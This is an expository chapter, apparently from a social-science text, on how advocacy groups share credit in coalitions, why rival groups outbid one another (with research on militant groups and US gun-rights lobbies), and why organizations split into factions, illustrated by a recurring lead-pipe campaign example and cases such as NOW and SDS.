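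The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the credit so that it sums to 100 percent. It treats the groups as joining the campaign one at a time, and each group's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. When the law needs all three groups, the last one to join gets all the credit for that order because its arrival secures the law. Each group is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third.

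Now suppose that the law needed the Law Centre's draft and some pressure from voters. Either Safe Taps or the League could have supplied that pressure alone, but all three groups took part.

| Order of arrival | Group that turns failure into success |
|---|---|
| Law Centre, Safe Taps, League | Safe Taps |
| Law Centre, League, Safe Taps | League |
| Safe Taps, Law Centre, League | Law Centre |
| Safe Taps, League, Law Centre | Law Centre |
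| League, Law Centre, Safe Taps | Law Centre |
| League, Safe Taps, Law Centre | Law Centre |

The Law Centre gets 2/3 of the credit, and Safe Taps and the League get 1/6 each. The simpler test would have given Safe Taps and the League nothing, because removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome, even though the law would have failed if neither had taken part.

Real campaigns often have this kind of duplication. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let legislators ban abortion. *Power to the Partner* (Dwidar 2022) recounts that about 40 organizations campaigned against it together as Kansans for Constitutional Freedom and won by a landslide. The margin was so wide that, for most members, the amendment would probably still have failed without that one organization. The simple test would then give those members no credit, however hard they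 worked.

The Shapley value would do better in principle, but calculating it requires knowing what every possible combination of groups would have achieved, and nobody observes more than one combination. Three groups have eight combinations, counting the one in which nobody takes part, and forty groups have more than a trillion.

Donors also can't tell from a group's share of the last victory what their next grant will achieve. Suppose Safe Taps and the League each have an independent 70 percent chance of raising enough pressure on the next bill. If the League works on the bill alongside Safe Taps, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 70 to 91 percent. The League may therefore be well worth funding as insurance, even if Safe Taps turns out to have been enough.

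### Why fair shares do not produce enough work

Even a perfectly fair division of credit would leave the problem of getting everyone to work hard enough. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a team whose joint result doesn't show how hard each member worked. He proved that no rule for dividing the whole reward among the members makes everyone work as hard as the team needs.

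Suppose the reward for the pipe campaign is future donations, which the three groups divide equally. One more day of lobbying would cost the League $600 and raise total donations by $900. The groups together would have a net gain of $300, but the League would receive only $300 of the donations and lose $300 overall, so it doesn't lobby for the extra day. Giving the League a larger share would strengthen its incentive to lobby but weaken the incentives of the other two groups.

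To put this generally, let *x* be the total reward and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the part that goes to group *i*. If the groups share out everything, then

*s*₁(*x*) + *s*₂(*x*) + *s*₃(*x*) = *x*

When *x* rises by a dollar, the three groups' parts together rise by a dollar. For each group to work as hard as the team needs, its own part would have to rise by the full dollar, which would take three dollars in total. Shapley shares also sum to the whole reward, so they have the same problem.

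When three groups each claim full credit for a law, the advantage is that each would gain the full value of its extra work if donors rewarded it as though it had won alone. But donors have limited money, and if they believe all three letters, they may divide the same gifts three ways. Holmström's solution needs an outsider who can withhold the reward, such as a foundation that promises each group a large grant if the law passes and nothing if it fails. Those terms would be harsh in politics, where a campaign can fail because of an election that no advocate could influence.

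The theorem is also too pessimistic about the lead-pipe groups, because they want the law for its own sake and can often see who is doing the work. In *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998), the political scientist Marie Hojnacki examined coalition lobbying on five issues. Groups were less likely to leave the work to others when the coalition coordinated its members' activities and when the members interacted often. She reasons that a group will work to protect its reputation with allies only if those allies can easily observe what it contributes.

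### What partners want from one another

Lobbying groups join coalitions all the time, although they should rarely do so if organizations need autonomy as much as Wilson thought. Hula drew on extensive interviews to explain why in *Lobbying Together*. In Dwidar's summary of Hula's findings, groups with policy goals join to save money, shape proposals and define the debate, while others want inside information or want to be seen standing with their allies. These different motives make credit easier to share than the arithmetic suggests. If the Law Centre mainly wants control of the draft and the League mainly wants its name on the announcement, each can have what it values most.

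In *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997), Hojnacki expected groups to weigh the better chance of success in an alliance against the need to keep a distinct identity. Working alone looked better when a group had a narrow interest in the issue and its potential allies had little to offer. Joining looked better when the opposition was strong or when the alliance included organizations that seemed pivotal to success. In the second lead-pipe example, the Law Centre is pivotal, so its partners have reason to let it take more of the credit if that keeps it in the campaign.

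Partners also differ in how much they do. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, interviewed interest groups, coalition representatives and congressional staff about American health policy. They describe joining as lending the coalition one's name, and some members do little more than that. Groups contributed more to coalitions whose members had ties to different political parties. Heaney and Leifeld suggest that such a mix signals a better chance of winning. Another possible reason is that groups with ties to different parties share fewer donors, so they lose less when a partner gets the credit.

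These studies explain why groups join coalitions and how hard they work in them, but not how often they quarrel over credit. According to the research Dwidar reviews, coalitions are most likely to break when partners clash over ideology, priorities or lobbying style. This could mean that quarrels over credit are usually minor, or that leaders underreport them. A leader who resents a partner's press release may prefer to tell an interviewer about a difference in priorities because it sounds less petty.

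### Whose version lasts

Advocates also compete with officials for credit. In *Claiming Credit*, Meyer (2000) argues that the accepted story of who caused a change can differ widely from what careful research would find. His most striking case is the American peace movement of the early 1980s. When the Cold War ended, supporters of Ronald Reagan credited his military spending and planned missile defenses, while Democrats in Congress, some of whom had earlier presented themselves as peace activists, credited forty years of bipartisan containment. Meyer cites research in Soviet archives that attributes the outcome to Western moderation instead, but most activists accepted some version of the official stories. The 1982 disarmament rally in New York had drawn a million people, yet a Nebraska group called Cat Lovers Against the Bomb dropped it from its fundraising calendar until Meyer wrote to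 ask for it back.

Many peace organizations had faded by then, which Meyer thinks is a large part of the explanation. A defunct group can't return reporters' calls or correct a rival's account. Moderate organizations are more likely to survive, so the accounts that last tend to give lobbying too much credit and mass protest too little, as he argues happened with SNCC.

A movement's ability to claim credit also depends on the kind of victory. Cleaner air benefits everybody, so any politician can claim credit for it. An environmentalist who joins the Environmental Protection Agency usually has to stop calling herself an activist, so her achievements there look like the agency's. By contrast, many people regard the election of a Black member of Congress from Georgia as an achievement of the civil rights movement, whatever he says about it.

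Meyer compared well-known movements but did not test his explanations on a systematic sample. He explains why a movement loses credit to officials more convincingly than how its organizations divide the remaining credit.

### Should a group claim victory?

The best reason to claim a victory is that people are more likely to join a campaign if they think earlier ones worked. In the 1980s activists opposed American intervention in Central America, and Meyer believes they helped prevent an invasion of Nicaragua. When the sociologist Christian Smith later interviewed them, most were, in Meyer's words, "mercilessly self-critical." Their modesty left the Reagan administration free to claim credit for the fall of Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and anyone considering a similar campaign would have found little to encourage them.

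But claiming a victory can make supporters complacent and rouse opponents. After American Supreme Court rulings on abortion, groups on both sides have often hurried to announce that they lost, because threats keep their supporters active. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook complained in 1995 that environmentalists had won most of their battles for twenty years and would not admit it, partly because alarming letters raise more money. Reviewers in *Environmental Science and Technology* replied that he took the remaining problems too lightly. A group that depends on donations by mail has to seem both effective and urgently needed. It can do this by announcing that it has won the pipe law and that the water companies are already trying to repeal it.

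Claiming credit can do more harm with partners and officials. If Safe Taps tells the newspapers that it forced the water minister to act, it insults the League and makes the minister look weak. Ministers want credit for the same reason that members of Congress do, so letting the minister have it is an easy way to reward her for her help. In 2000 Jackie Goldberg, a Los Angeles city councilwoman and former activist, used her swing vote on convention funding to win protesters a prime site near the Democratic convention. The press treated this as her personal achievement, and she defended it as an official's duty to protect free speech without mentioning her activist past, but the protesters still got the site. The peace movement's experience suggests that giving away credit hurts a movement if it never tells its own supporters what it did.

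### Joint announcements and evaluation by contribution

Partners can share credit by putting all their names on a press release or a letter to a government agency. FARE, an American food allergy charity, advises coalitions to share credit because members need it to raise money and recruit, though this is practical advice rather than a test result. A joint announcement makes it harder for one partner to claim the whole victory, but it also gives a group that lent only its name the same credit as one that worked for two years. The partners usually know how much each group did, but donors do not. The League and Safe Taps could agree before the vote on who will speak to the press and what each may tell its own members.

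Funders can also ask whether a group made a credible contribution to a law, rather than whether it caused the law. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed a method for this called contribution analysis. An evaluator using it writes down how the group's work was supposed to lead to the result, gathers evidence for each step, looks for other explanations and revises the account where the evidence is weak. For the League, this could mean checking whether legislators who met its parents changed their position afterwards, and whether the Law Centre or an approaching election better explains any change.

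Under this method, several groups can be credited with contributing, which removes some of the pressure to exaggerate. But it produces a reasoned judgment, not a percentage, so a foundation with one grant to give still has to compare the groups. Much of the evidence also comes from interviews with people who have their own reasons to praise or ignore a group.

Documents can partly check a claim of credit. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the wording in organizations' public comments appeared in final federal rules. Her data cover 15,000 organizations and about 2,000 coalitions from 2000 to 2016. If the Law Centre's exact definition of a lead pipe appears in the ministry's final rule but not in its earlier draft, the Centre has better evidence of its influence than a press release. But the software would not detect the influence of the League's parents, who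 may have persuaded the minister to issue a rule at all without writing a word of it. Matching text also shows only that a coalition's comment resembled the rule, not which of the groups that signed it did the work.

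## Outbidding: why rivals raise their demands

Suppose the new pipe law gives water companies twenty years to finish the work, and Safe Taps celebrates it as a victory. Clean Water Now had no part in passing the law, so it can't claim credit. But it can write to the same donors, calling the twenty-year deadline a betrayal and saying it will accept no more than two years. This is outbidding: making more extreme demands or taking more drastic action than a rival to win its supporters. If the letter wins over donors, Safe Taps has a reason to demand two years as well, even if neither group expects the legislature to agree.

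### From ethnic parties to armed groups

The idea of outbidding comes from research on elections in ethnically divided countries, notably by Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle in 1972 and Donald Horowitz in 1985. Two parties that compete for a whole electorate tend to move toward the middle, where they can take votes from each other. A party that speaks for one ethnic group gains little from moderating, because members of other groups rarely vote for it. It has more to fear from a new party that accuses it of betraying the group. In *Is Federalism Conducive to Ethnic Outbidding?*, Zuber uses "outbidding" to describe how ethnic parties compete by adopting ever more radical positions on ethnic issues.

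Mia Bloom applied the idea of outbidding to suicide attacks in *Dying to Kill* (2005). She argued that competing Palestinian groups used such attacks to prove their militancy after the peace process with Israel failed, as Nemeth recounts in *The Effect of Competition on Terrorist Group Operations* (2013). She expected groups to compete this way only where the public accepted the violence. Palestinian support for suicide attacks rose from as low as 24 percent in the late 1990s to 85 percent in October 2001.

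*The Strategies of Terrorism*, by Kydd and Walter, gives two conditions for outbidding. At least two groups must be competing to lead the same side, and the people they want to lead must be unsure which group best represents them. A group might be a determined champion or a stooge of the enemy, and supporters can't tell which from its speeches. An attack is more convincing because the group must make sacrifices to carry it out.

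Supporters must also prefer the more militant group, and Kydd and Walter explain why they might. A negotiator who rejects deals that you would accept may get you a better offer. If the other side can't be trusted to keep any agreement, you will need a fighter anyway. And since power tempts leaders to settle for too little, it may be safer to choose someone more extreme than yourself.

On this account, the enemy's response matters little. A group may gain supporters from an attack that wins no concession, just as Clean Water Now may gain donors by demanding a deadline that no official will discuss.

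### A worked example

Suppose a hundred people support the campaign against lead pipes. Seventy moderates would be content with a twenty-year deadline and give $10 each, or $700 in total. Thirty committed supporters want the pipes replaced in two years and give $50 each, or $1,500 in total. If people give only to groups that make the demand they favor, a group that depends on donations will raise more by demanding two years, even if officials will negotiate only over deadlines close to twenty years.

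A rival matters because it gives the committed supporters another group to fund. If Safe Taps were the only group, they might settle for its twenty-year demand and give it $30 each. Safe Taps would raise $1,600, more than the $1,500 it could get by demanding two years. But if Clean Water Now appears and demands two years, the committed supporters leave and Safe Taps raises only $700. If Safe Taps also switched to two years, it could split the committed supporters equally with Clean Water Now and collect $750.

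Both groups would then demand something officials refuse to discuss, and the moderates would have no group to support. The campaign would raise $1,500, instead of the $2,200 it would have raised if Safe Taps had kept its position.

Safe Taps gains only $50 by switching, so small changes in the numbers can reverse its choice.

| Change in the example | Safe Taps keeps twenty years | Safe Taps switches to two |
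|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $750 |
| Committed supporters give $40 each | $700 | $600 |
| 25 committed supporters and 75 moderates | $750 | $625 |
| Moderates give $12 each | $840 | $750 |
| A foundation gives $500 to any group that officials consult | $1,200 | $750 |

The moderates give $700, so Safe Taps gains by matching its rival's two-year demand only if the committed supporters give more than $1,400 in total, because it would get half of their money. Clean Water Now gains by demanding two years whenever the committed supporters give more than $350, because copying Safe Taps would bring it only half of the moderates' money. Between $350 and $1,400, one group makes the drastic demand and the other stays moderate. Competition for donors can therefore lead rivals to settle on different demands, as well as push them all to the extreme.

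### Tests on militant groups

Most of the statistical tests concern terrorism, because large databases record who attacked whom. In *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?*, Findley and Young (2012) analyzed terrorism around the world from 1970 to 2004. They found little evidence that outbidding increases suicide attacks, and even less that it increases terrorist attacks in general.

Nemeth instead compared individual groups, using data he assembled on 27,586 domestic attacks by 361 organizations. He assumed that a group competes only with others in the same country that share its ideology. His measure of competition is 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, so it equals 1 for a monopoly and 4 for four equal groups. Between 1970 and 1997, each group carried out roughly seven fewer attacks a year when competition was higher by the equivalent of about one more group. Nemeth suggests that groups leave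 the dangerous work to others because they all benefit if the cause advances.

In his abstract, he nevertheless claims support for outbidding because the reduction in attacks was smaller in societies that tolerated more violence. This pattern held for religious and nationalist groups but not for left-wing ones. When he analyzed all the groups together, the reduction became smaller as tolerance rose but never disappeared.

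Nemeth's measure may also exaggerate the reduction. He calculated each group's share of the market from its attacks, and if no group of a given ideology attacked in a year, he gave them all equal shares. Peaceful years with several groups therefore count as highly competitive. He compared attacks with the previous year's competition, but this may not fix the problem, because one peaceful year probably tends to follow another.

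In *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks*, Conrad and Greene studied how shocking attacks were, not how many there were. They ranked attacks on infrastructure lowest, attacks on soldiers, police and officials higher, and attacks on civilians highest, and recorded the worst attack in each country each year. Across 3,043 country-years from 1981 to 2004, each additional terrorist group was associated with about twice the odds of a worse category. When they excluded country-years without attacks, the increase in odds per additional group fell to 52 percent.

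A country with more groups has more chances of suffering a terrible attack even if no group changes its behavior, so these results do not necessarily mean that groups became more brutal. Conrad and Greene adjusted for each country's average number of attacks since 1970, which only partly solves this problem. The problem is smaller in their analysis of individual organizations in the Middle East and North Africa, where each additional terrorist group was associated with only about 8 percent higher odds.

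In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) argue that correlations like these cannot refute outbidding. They modeled Hamas and Fatah as pulling Palestinian opinion back and forth, and fitted the model to monthly data from 1994 to 2018. They then estimated what each group would have done if it had expected no attacks by the other. By that comparison, competition from Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent. Competition from Fatah made Hamas 4 percent less violent between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was far more popular, but more violent after that.

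A rival can therefore discourage a group as well as provoke it. A group that is far behind may decide that catching up would take too much effort, and the leading group can then ease off. If both effects occur, a study of many countries could find a positive relationship, a negative one or none.

This reply protects the theory from its failed tests but makes it harder to disprove. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco address this problem by testing their model against alternatives. Theirs fitted the data better than a model in which the groups did not compete for popularity and one in which they simply responded to each other's attacks. This is good evidence for outbidding between Hamas and Fatah, the rivalry that inspired the theory, but they do not claim that outbidding explains all the violence even there.

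Armed groups also compete by being less violent than their rivals. *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) gives the example of the Haganah, a Jewish militia in British-ruled Palestine, which often avoided terrorist attacks while its rivals Irgun and Lehi carried them out. The Haganah presented its restraint as the better way to win a Jewish state.

### Gun rights organizations

The theory only partly applies to lawful advocacy. An attack takes substantial resources and is hard to fake, whereas a letter costs the same to print whether it demands two years or twenty. Donors learn more about a group's commitment when the group loses something by making its demand, such as a seat on the ministry's advisory committee.

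American gun politics looks like a clear case of outbidding. Gun Owners of America (GOA) was founded in 1976. According to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, it has always presented itself as a "no-compromise" alternative to the much larger National Rifle Association (NRA). GOA opposes every restriction on firearms and wants to abolish the federal agency that enforces gun laws. It also attacks politicians on its own side. After Republican senator John Cornyn negotiated a gun bill with Democrats, GOA's Aidan Johnston accused him of "capitulation to gun control" in the Daily Caller's *Gun Owners Of America Comes Out Swinging Against John Cornyn* (2024).

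GOA and similar groups have grown quickly. Bearing Arms' *The Guardian Admits What We've Been Telling Them About NRA* (2023) quotes tax records showing that GOA's revenue rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $8.7 million in 2021. In the Washington Post's *The NRA has weakened*, Dudley Brown, a longtime critic of the NRA's willingness to compromise, said the budget of his National Association for Gun Rights had grown from about $6 million in 2019 to $15 million.

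However, GOA had already held its hard line for decades when this growth began, so that alone can't explain the timing. The NRA's troubles better explain much of the growth. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gun Owners of America steps into the spotlight as NRA's power fades*, the NRA lost hundreds of thousands of members after allegations of fraud, then cut popular training programs and lost more. Someone who quits because leaders misspent the dues doesn't necessarily want a group with more extreme demands.

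A group could also grow without taking a hard line. The Trace (2024) reports that the United States Concealed Carry Association, whose brand was relatively nonpartisan, went from over 300,000 members to over 800,000, growing rapidly during the pandemic surge in gun buying. Its revenue may well exceed the NRA's.

GOA has had access to officials despite its refusal to compromise, at least under a friendly government. NPR's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration* (2026) describes representatives of both the NRA and GOA standing beside officials when the Justice Department announced plans in 2026 to loosen firearms rules. Pratt (2026), in *Written Testimony*, still called GOA "the only no-compromise gun lobby in Washington" on the cover of his Senate submission. Johnston (2026), in *Gun Owners Must Vote So Congress And Trump Can Continue To Deliver*, wrote that GOA was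 working with the administration to improve its draft rules. A group can evidently take a hard line with its supporters while it negotiates details with officials.

If outbidding was at work, the NRA should have hardened its own demands as it lost supporters to GOA. Membership and revenue figures can't show whether it did. A proper test would compare the NRA's positions before and after GOA's growth and account for changes in the Republican Party.

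Budgets also do not show which appeals brought in the money. An organization could find out by randomly splitting its mailing list in half and sending each half a letter with a different demand. The letters should be equally alarming, because donors may respond to fear rather than to the demand.

### Why many groups do not escalate

In the table above, a foundation grant to groups that officials consult was enough to keep Safe Taps moderate. Officials can have the same effect by letting moderate groups win something. Kydd and Walter recommend this to governments facing armed outbidding because it shows supporters that moderation works. For example, the water ministry could agree to replace the pipes in schools first and let Safe Taps announce it. Kydd and Walter also suggest encouraging rival groups to unite, which removes the competition but may leave the government with a stronger opponent.

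A varied membership also restrains groups from raising their demands. The Parents' Water League needs its moderate members to host meetings and run chapters, so if seventy of them left, it would lose their work as well as their $700.

Drastic action carries legal risks that drastic demands usually do not. A blockade can lead to arrests, fines and lawsuits, and Safe Taps could lose its office and savings. It may prefer to let the Copper Brigade run the blockades and still benefit from the attention they bring to lead pipes, much as Nemeth suggests that armed groups leave attacks to others. Groups in separate niches have even less reason to escalate, because they aren't losing supporters to each other.

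### Telling strategy from conviction

Clean Water Now may demand a two-year deadline because its leaders believe that a slower plan will poison children. Its letter to donors would look the same if it were written to win over Safe Taps's supporters, so the demand alone doesn't reveal its motive.

The timing of a change is more informative. If Clean Water Now moved from twenty years to two just after a rival appeared, and no new research on lead had come out, strategy is the more likely explanation. If it moved after a study found more harm than expected, or after officials broke a promise, its leaders may have changed their minds. The same question applies to the radicalization of SNCC and CORE in the 1960s.

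Private records can help show why a group raised its demands. Minutes, for example, may show whether leaders discussed the merits of a deadline or its effect on donations. Comparing what a group tells officials with what it tells donors can also help, although even a sincere group may keep a fallback position to itself.

The best evidence of a group's sincerity comes from times when its convictions conflict with its income. A group that keeps its demand while donors leave is probably sincere. Gun Owners of America held its position for decades while the NRA was far more prominent, which suggests conviction even if the position later became profitable.

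The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka used suicide attacks while they had many Tamil competitors and carried out fewer attacks after defeating them, which fits outbidding. But according to Nemeth's account of Bloom's research, the Tigers' supporters had also tired of the war by 2001, so the Tigers may have been responding to their supporters instead.

Competition could still affect a movement's demands if every leader were sincere, and exposing cynical leaders would then not be a remedy. Committed donors can make a movement more extreme by giving more to groups that want two years than moderates give to groups that want twenty, just as grants can make it more moderate without changing anyone's mind.

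## Factions and splits inside organizations

Suppose the Parents' Water League has endorsed the twenty-year deadline, but some of its members agree with Clean Water Now that the pipes must be removed within two years. They could send their donations to Clean Water Now, but they have run League chapters for years and would rather change the League. If they organize to do that and fail, they may leave anyway, and perhaps take their chapters with them.

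### Factions, schisms, expulsions and spin-offs

Members who share a complaint become a faction only when they organize, for instance by meeting separately and running their own candidates for the board. In *Political Parties*, Janda uses a scale to measure how factional a party is. Near the bottom of the scale, disagreements over strategy are visible, but no faction has formed. Higher up, a party has a small faction, and higher still, that faction has its own formal organization. Janda counts a faction as large when it includes about a quarter of the membership.

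In a schism, a faction leaves to form or join another organization. In an expulsion, the organization forces dissenters out, as the American Federation of Labor (AFL) did in the 1930s to unions that wanted to organize whole industries instead of separate crafts. In a planned spin-off, an organization sets up a separate body without a quarrel. The National Organization for Women (NOW), an American feminist group founded in 1966, did this when it created a legal fund in 1970, much as the NAACP had done three decades earlier.

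Factions can also remain inside an organization for a long time. Italy's Christian Democrats governed for decades with organized factions. The party collapsed in the mid-1990s, and Boucek (2009), in *Rethinking Factionalism*, attributes the collapse to the factions pulling it apart.

### From a tactical dispute to a split

Suppose some League members want to join the Copper Brigade's blockades. At first, members argue about whether a blockade would work, and the League could settle that by trying one. Then opponents say that the League is a group of law-abiding parents, and supporters answer that its founders were parents who refused to wait. After that, a compromise of one blockade a year satisfies neither side, because each now thinks the other is turning the League into something else.

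The social psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher based a model of schism on this kind of shift. They studied the Italian Communist Party, which became the Democratic Party of the Left in 1991 while a minority broke away to found Communist Refoundation, and the Church of England, which lost several hundred clergy after voting in 1992 to ordain women as priests. Supporters of each change thought it expressed what the group had always stood for, while opponents thought it destroyed that. An opponent who leaves may not think she is abandoning her group, since she believes the group she joined no longer exists.

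In later surveys of Anglican clergy, Sani and John Todman found that opponents of women's ordination who saw it as a betrayal of the Church's identity felt less attached to the Church and were more willing to join a breakaway group, especially if they doubted that anyone would listen to their objections. The surveys measured intentions rather than departures, and a priest who has already decided to leave may say the Church won't listen to justify his decision. Still, being heard seems a plausible reason to stay. The Church provided special bishops for parishes that rejected women priests, but it also made leaving cheaper by giving financial help to clergy who resigned.

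The League's dissenters face a similar choice. Suppose staying in a League that never blockades anything is worth 0 to them, and winning the League over is worth 100. A small group of their own would be worth 40, but they would lose friends, donors and office space worth 15 by starting it, so leaving is worth 25. Staying to argue is worth 100 times their chance of winning, so they should leave if they think that chance is below 25 percent. If a foundation offers the new group a free office and their losses fall to 5, they should leave at any chance below 35 percent.

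More money can cause a split even if nobody's opinions change. Zald and McCarthy expected more spin-offs when supporters have money to spare. Kretschmer likewise argues in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that schisms are common when a movement is booming, because new groups can find support and members have less reason to settle their differences. Such splits attract little notice if the original organization survives. When a movement shrinks, observers look for a cause and find the quarrels, some of which may have been there from the beginning.

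Who will end up on which side is less clear. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, proposed that conflict splits a group along the boundaries between existing subgroups, and they tested the idea with a scenario study and two laboratory experiments on small task groups. In the League, that might mean tenants against homeowners. But Walder and Chu (2020) summarize research on China's Cultural Revolution which found that the warring factions came from splits among rebels who had set out together to overthrow the local authorities. The factions did not represent groups with opposed interests from the start.

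### Structures and outside pressures

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that exclusive organizations split more than inclusive ones. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer 2019) quotes their description of inclusive groups as "split-resistant." A Safe Taps donor who dislikes the twenty-year deadline can also give to Clean Water Now, and so has no need to fight over Safe Taps. A dissatisfied member of the Copper Brigade doesn't have that option, because the group forbids other memberships.

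The way an organization makes decisions also affects whether it splits. The American sociologist William Gamson found that groups with centralized authority were less likely to split. Kretschmer cites two decentralized groups that split as they grew, Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which opposed the Vietnam War, and the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power. Newcomers brought different aims and lacked the ties that existing members had to one another. Requiring everyone to agree can work among thirty friends, but in a group of several hundred it lets any faction block a decision.

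Local autonomy is another remedy besides central control. Kretschmer also describes large, formal organizations whose chapters and committees can choose their own methods. If the League let each chapter decide about blockades, dissenters could get much of what they wanted without leaving. The League might still have trouble if newspapers or courts held the whole organization responsible for what one chapter did.

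In a 1997 study, Deborah Balser looked for causes of factional conflict outside the organization. She compared the radical environmental group Earth First! with SDS, the AFL and the civil rights group SNCC. In her account, the chance of political success, repression, access to resources and relations with other organizations could all start or worsen factional conflict. When SDS had less chance of influencing the government, one wing became more willing to use violence, while the other argued that throwing rocks and bottles at police would lose public support. Government agents can also cause division directly by infiltrating a group or discrediting its leaders.

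Balser's argument seems to conflict with Zald and McCarthy's expectation that repression pushes organizations together. Both can be right, because separate organizations can share lawyers and still keep their own tactics, but members of one organization have to agree on a response. Some will want to avoid whatever provokes the police, and others will see that as giving up. Balser's four cases were all organizations known for their internal conflicts, so we can't use them to estimate how many others came under the same pressure and held together.

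### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

The best-known evidence that splits do harm comes from Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample of 53 American groups that challenged established interests between 1800 and 1945, and asked whether each had won acceptance as a legitimate spokesman and whether it had won new advantages for the people it represented. Forty-nine percent won new advantages, according to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005). Groups that had split were less likely to succeed, and Gamson concluded that factionalism deserved its bad reputation.

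Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that formal schism was Gamson's only measure of internal conflict, although he also wrote about disputes and factions. He counted a group whose members fought for years but stayed together as unsplit, so his data can't show that arguing hurts a group.

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reviews other researchers' reanalyses of the same 53 groups, which used methods that consider several factors at once. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that the three most important predictors of success were, in order, not seeking to displace an opponent, having many allies, and the absence of factionalism. Scott Frey and colleagues (1992) used three versions of the sample and also found that groups without factional splits won more. They suggested that factions compete for resources and spend their energy on each other. Jack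 Goldstone, by contrast, concluded in 1980 that a group's success depended on broad national crises and that its organization and tactics had no effect.

This evidence doesn't settle whether splits cause failure. Gamson's critics complained that his design was static, and the order of events matters here. Suppose that 26 of the 53 groups succeeded, and that every split came after the group had already succeeded or failed. If five of the successful groups and sixteen of the failures then split, 24 percent of the split groups would be successes, compared with 66 percent of the others, even though no split had caused a failure. Members may be more likely to leave a group that is losing.

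Gamson also judged each organization by its own record. If a breakaway group won what its parent could not, the parent would still count as a split group that failed, even though the cause had gained. This matters for NOW, whose departing members founded their own organizations.

### The National Organization for Women

The National Organization for Women (NOW) lost two sets of members in its first years, and one participant wondered whether it would have any left. When NOW endorsed abortion rights, at the urging of more radical East Coast chapters, conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference. They later formed the Women's Equity Action League (WEAL). Many members with ties to labor unions left when NOW endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Unions had long supported special workplace protections for women, which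 the amendment would have invalidated.

The sociologist Kelsy Kretschmer describes the Women's Equity Action League (WEAL), which split from the National Organization for Women (NOW), as a haven for women who were uncomfortable with polarizing issues such as abortion. University administrators and members of Congress could work with WEAL without taking a position on abortion. In 1970 WEAL began filing sex discrimination complaints against universities that held federal contracts. The evidence behind those complaints helped win passage of Title IX, the 1972 law that bars sex discrimination in federally funded education.

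A third breakaway group was much less successful. Ti-Grace Atkinson, president of NOW's New York chapter, resigned in 1968 after the chapter rejected her plan to replace elected officers with members chosen by lot. She founded The Feminists, a highly exclusive group that, among other rules, allowed no more than a third of its members to live with men. Atkinson soon quit, and the group dissolved within about five years. Its ideas may have had more influence than its size suggests, but as an organization it behaved much as Zald and Ash would have expected.

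NOW also lost members who came to oppose it. Its Ohio members expelled Pat Goltz, who campaigned against abortion and had co-founded Feminists for Life. Feminists for Life survived by finding supporters in the anti-abortion movement, so its survival did not advance NOW's position on abortion.

WEAL's early success was probably due in good part to its doing work that NOW was not already doing and asking little of its members. Three or four breakaway groups are too few to prove this, and WEAL eventually closed too, in 1989.

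The issues that caused the early splits did not divide the two sides for long. WEAL added abortion rights to its own platform within a few years, and the United Auto Workers, a union whose members had helped found NOW, endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1970. Ghaziani and Kretschmer argue that the fights helped settle what feminism stood for, and that NOW's prominence turned its positions into central principles of the movement. NOW might have kept more members by waiting, but if its early stand helped change others' minds, waiting would have meant losing some of that influence.

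### Names, lists, money and chapters

After a split, the two sides must also settle who keeps what. They can divide a bank balance, and both can use copies of the same mailing list, though they will then compete for the same donors. Chapters are harder to divide because their members may disagree with one another. A departing group can also withdraw help that never appeared in the accounts. NOW had relied on the United Auto Workers for office services and had to replace those services after the vote on the amendment.

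After a split, the name is the hardest thing to share, because its value depends on people associating it with one organization. When Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) broke up at its convention in June 1969, both sides claimed to be the real SDS. The faction that became the Weathermen kept the national office and its records, but its opponents kept organizing under the same name, so a student who heard that SDS had called a demonstration could not be sure which faction had called it.

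Sani and Reicher's model may explain why people hold on to a name even when a new one would be easier. If each side believes the other has betrayed the organization's true identity, taking a new name looks like admitting that the other side is the real heir. Meanwhile, supporters keep sending gifts and complaints to the wrong group, which gives the leaders new reasons to quarrel long after the split. The dispute over the initials "NAACP" lasted for decades even though the two groups had initially separated by agreement.

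Organizations could prevent some of this by deciding in advance who owns the name and whether a chapter that leaves may keep its money and list. These rules also change members' reasons for staying. A League chapter that can keep everything has more influence over the League because it can threaten to leave, while members of a chapter that must give up everything may stay and fight for control instead.

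### Wasted strength or wider range?

Infighting can reduce a movement's influence at an important moment. In the 1980s and 1990s, American feminists fought one another over pornography, and the sociologist Nancy Whittier found that their organizations therefore stayed out of the major policy campaigns about it. This gave religious conservatives more room to define the issue. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which called for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, also stalled while moderate lobbyists struggled for control with radicals who broke into weapons sites.

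The freeze campaign can also be an argument for splitting. Its moderates wanted to keep elected officials receptive, and its radicals thought polite lobbying missed the point. While they fought over one campaign, each side could obstruct the other. In separate organizations, each could at least have pursued its own plan, though officials might still have blamed the lobbyists for the break-ins.

Gerlach (1971) described repeated splits as a basic pattern of movements, though the competing segments sometimes acted together. Kretschmer makes a similar case about the antinuclear movement of the 1980s, arguing that its many new groups gave people more reasons and ways to take part. But the public was already alarmed about nuclear war, so people might have joined anyway. Many of the new groups also had not broken away from existing ones.

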